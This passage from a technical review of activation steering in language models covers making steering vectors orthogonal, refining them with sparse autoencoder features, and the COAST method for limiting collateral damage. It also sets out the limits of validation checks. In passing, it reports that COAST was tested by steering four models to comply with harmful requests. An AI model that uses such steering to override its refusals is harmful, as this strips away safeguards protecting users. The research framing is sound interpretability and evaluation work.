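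The direction to remove is usually another steering vector, which may also encode more than its intended concept. Suppose the politeness vector is (1, 0.5), where the first number is politeness and the second is length. The length vector is (0.5, 1) because longer answers in its examples were also more polite. Making the politeness vector orthogonal to the length vector gives (0.6, −0.3), which has 40% less politeness and shortens answers instead of lengthening them.

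Making vectors orthogonal also does not remove the links between concepts inside the model. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) built vectors for five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and made them orthogonal in several ways. A judge model scored each trait from 1 to 5. In Llama 3 8B, the target trait's score differed by an average of 3.1 points between steering up and steering down with the original vectors, and the score of the most affected other trait also differed by 3.1. With fully orthogonal vectors, the differences were 3.1 points for the target trait and 2.9 for the other trait.

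These shifts are close to the largest possible difference of 4 points, so weaker steering might have shown a larger benefit. Each figure also seems to be an average over only eight to ten questions, and the judge may be biased against rating someone as both very open and neurotic. But the repair clearly didn't make the traits independent.

It also had drawbacks. For openness, fluency fell from 5.0 to 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to 2.8 when steering down, although the figures for the original vectors come from an earlier paper, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025). One way of making the vectors orthogonal reversed two of them, so that steering towards conscientiousness lowered it by 3 points. This probably happened because the algorithm can return a vector pointing backwards, so a repaired vector needs checking again. In the earlier paper, strict orthogonality made steering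 substantially weaker, so the researchers applied it only to pairs of vectors with a cosine above 0.5.

Two other results support this. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, the vectors for five traits were almost orthogonal to begin with, with no cosine above 0.09, but steering with one could still change the behaviours that others targeted. *ORBIT* (2026) finds that the same two vectors can be nearly orthogonal in one layer and strongly opposed in another, so a repair in one layer may not hold in the next.

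One can subtract selected features from a vector instead of removing a whole direction. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) subtracts sparse autoencoder features whose descriptions look irrelevant to the concept, so the result depends on how accurate the descriptions are.

### Minimising collateral damage

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, keep the steering vector and change how they apply it. If h is the original activation, x the steered one and f the direction of some other feature, they define *collateral damage* as

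damage = average over f of [f · (x − h)]² = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of f fᵀ. Since nobody can list all the features, they compute Σ from ordinary activations instead. Their method, COAST, keeps the length of the activation fixed, requires a certain cosine with the target direction, and searches for the x that does the least damage.

The tests of COAST steered four models to comply with harmful requests and measured their accuracy on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same rate of compliance, accuracy was up to 20% higher than with ordinary addition. But a much simpler method, which rotates the activation straight towards the target, did almost as well. In Llama 3.1 8B, both methods got the model to comply with about 52% of requests, with accuracies of 65.7% for COAST and 66.0% for the rotation. COAST's largest gain in compliance over the rotation was 2 points, and in one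 model it did slightly worse. Most of the advantage over addition therefore seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed.

Nguyen and colleagues also report a correlation stronger than −0.9 between damage and accuracy in Qwen2.5-14B. However, the points they compare differ in steering strength. Stronger steering moves the activation further and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of distance would correlate strongly with accuracy.

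COAST treats the target direction as correct and avoids whatever varies most in ordinary activations, whether or not the user wants it, so it can make an impure vector better or worse. Ignoring the fixed-norm constraint, the least damaging change is proportional to Σ⁻¹v. For example, if v has components of 1 for politeness and 0.5 for text length, and Σ is diagonal with entries of 1 for politeness and 4 for length because length varies more in ordinary text, the change is proportional to (1, 0.125), which is mostly politeness. If the entries of Σ are swapped, the change is proportional to (0.25, 0.5), with twice as much length as politeness.

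### What a passed check leaves open

A vector can pass all seven steps and still contain something unwanted, because different vectors can have the same measured effects. Passing supports using the vector under conditions similar to those tested, but does not show what the vector contains. For example, a trigger phrase missing from the test prompts could bring out an unwanted component.

Rare failures are hard to rule out even for behaviours the user measures. If 300 test answers contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an assistant that answers a million questions a day would fail about 10,000 times a day.

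Most tests also cover only single answers. Xenos and colleagues found that several steering methods drifted over 20-turn conversations, so a vector that works well in the first answer may not work well in the twentieth. Adding a second vector or changing the assistant's general instructions creates a new combination to test.
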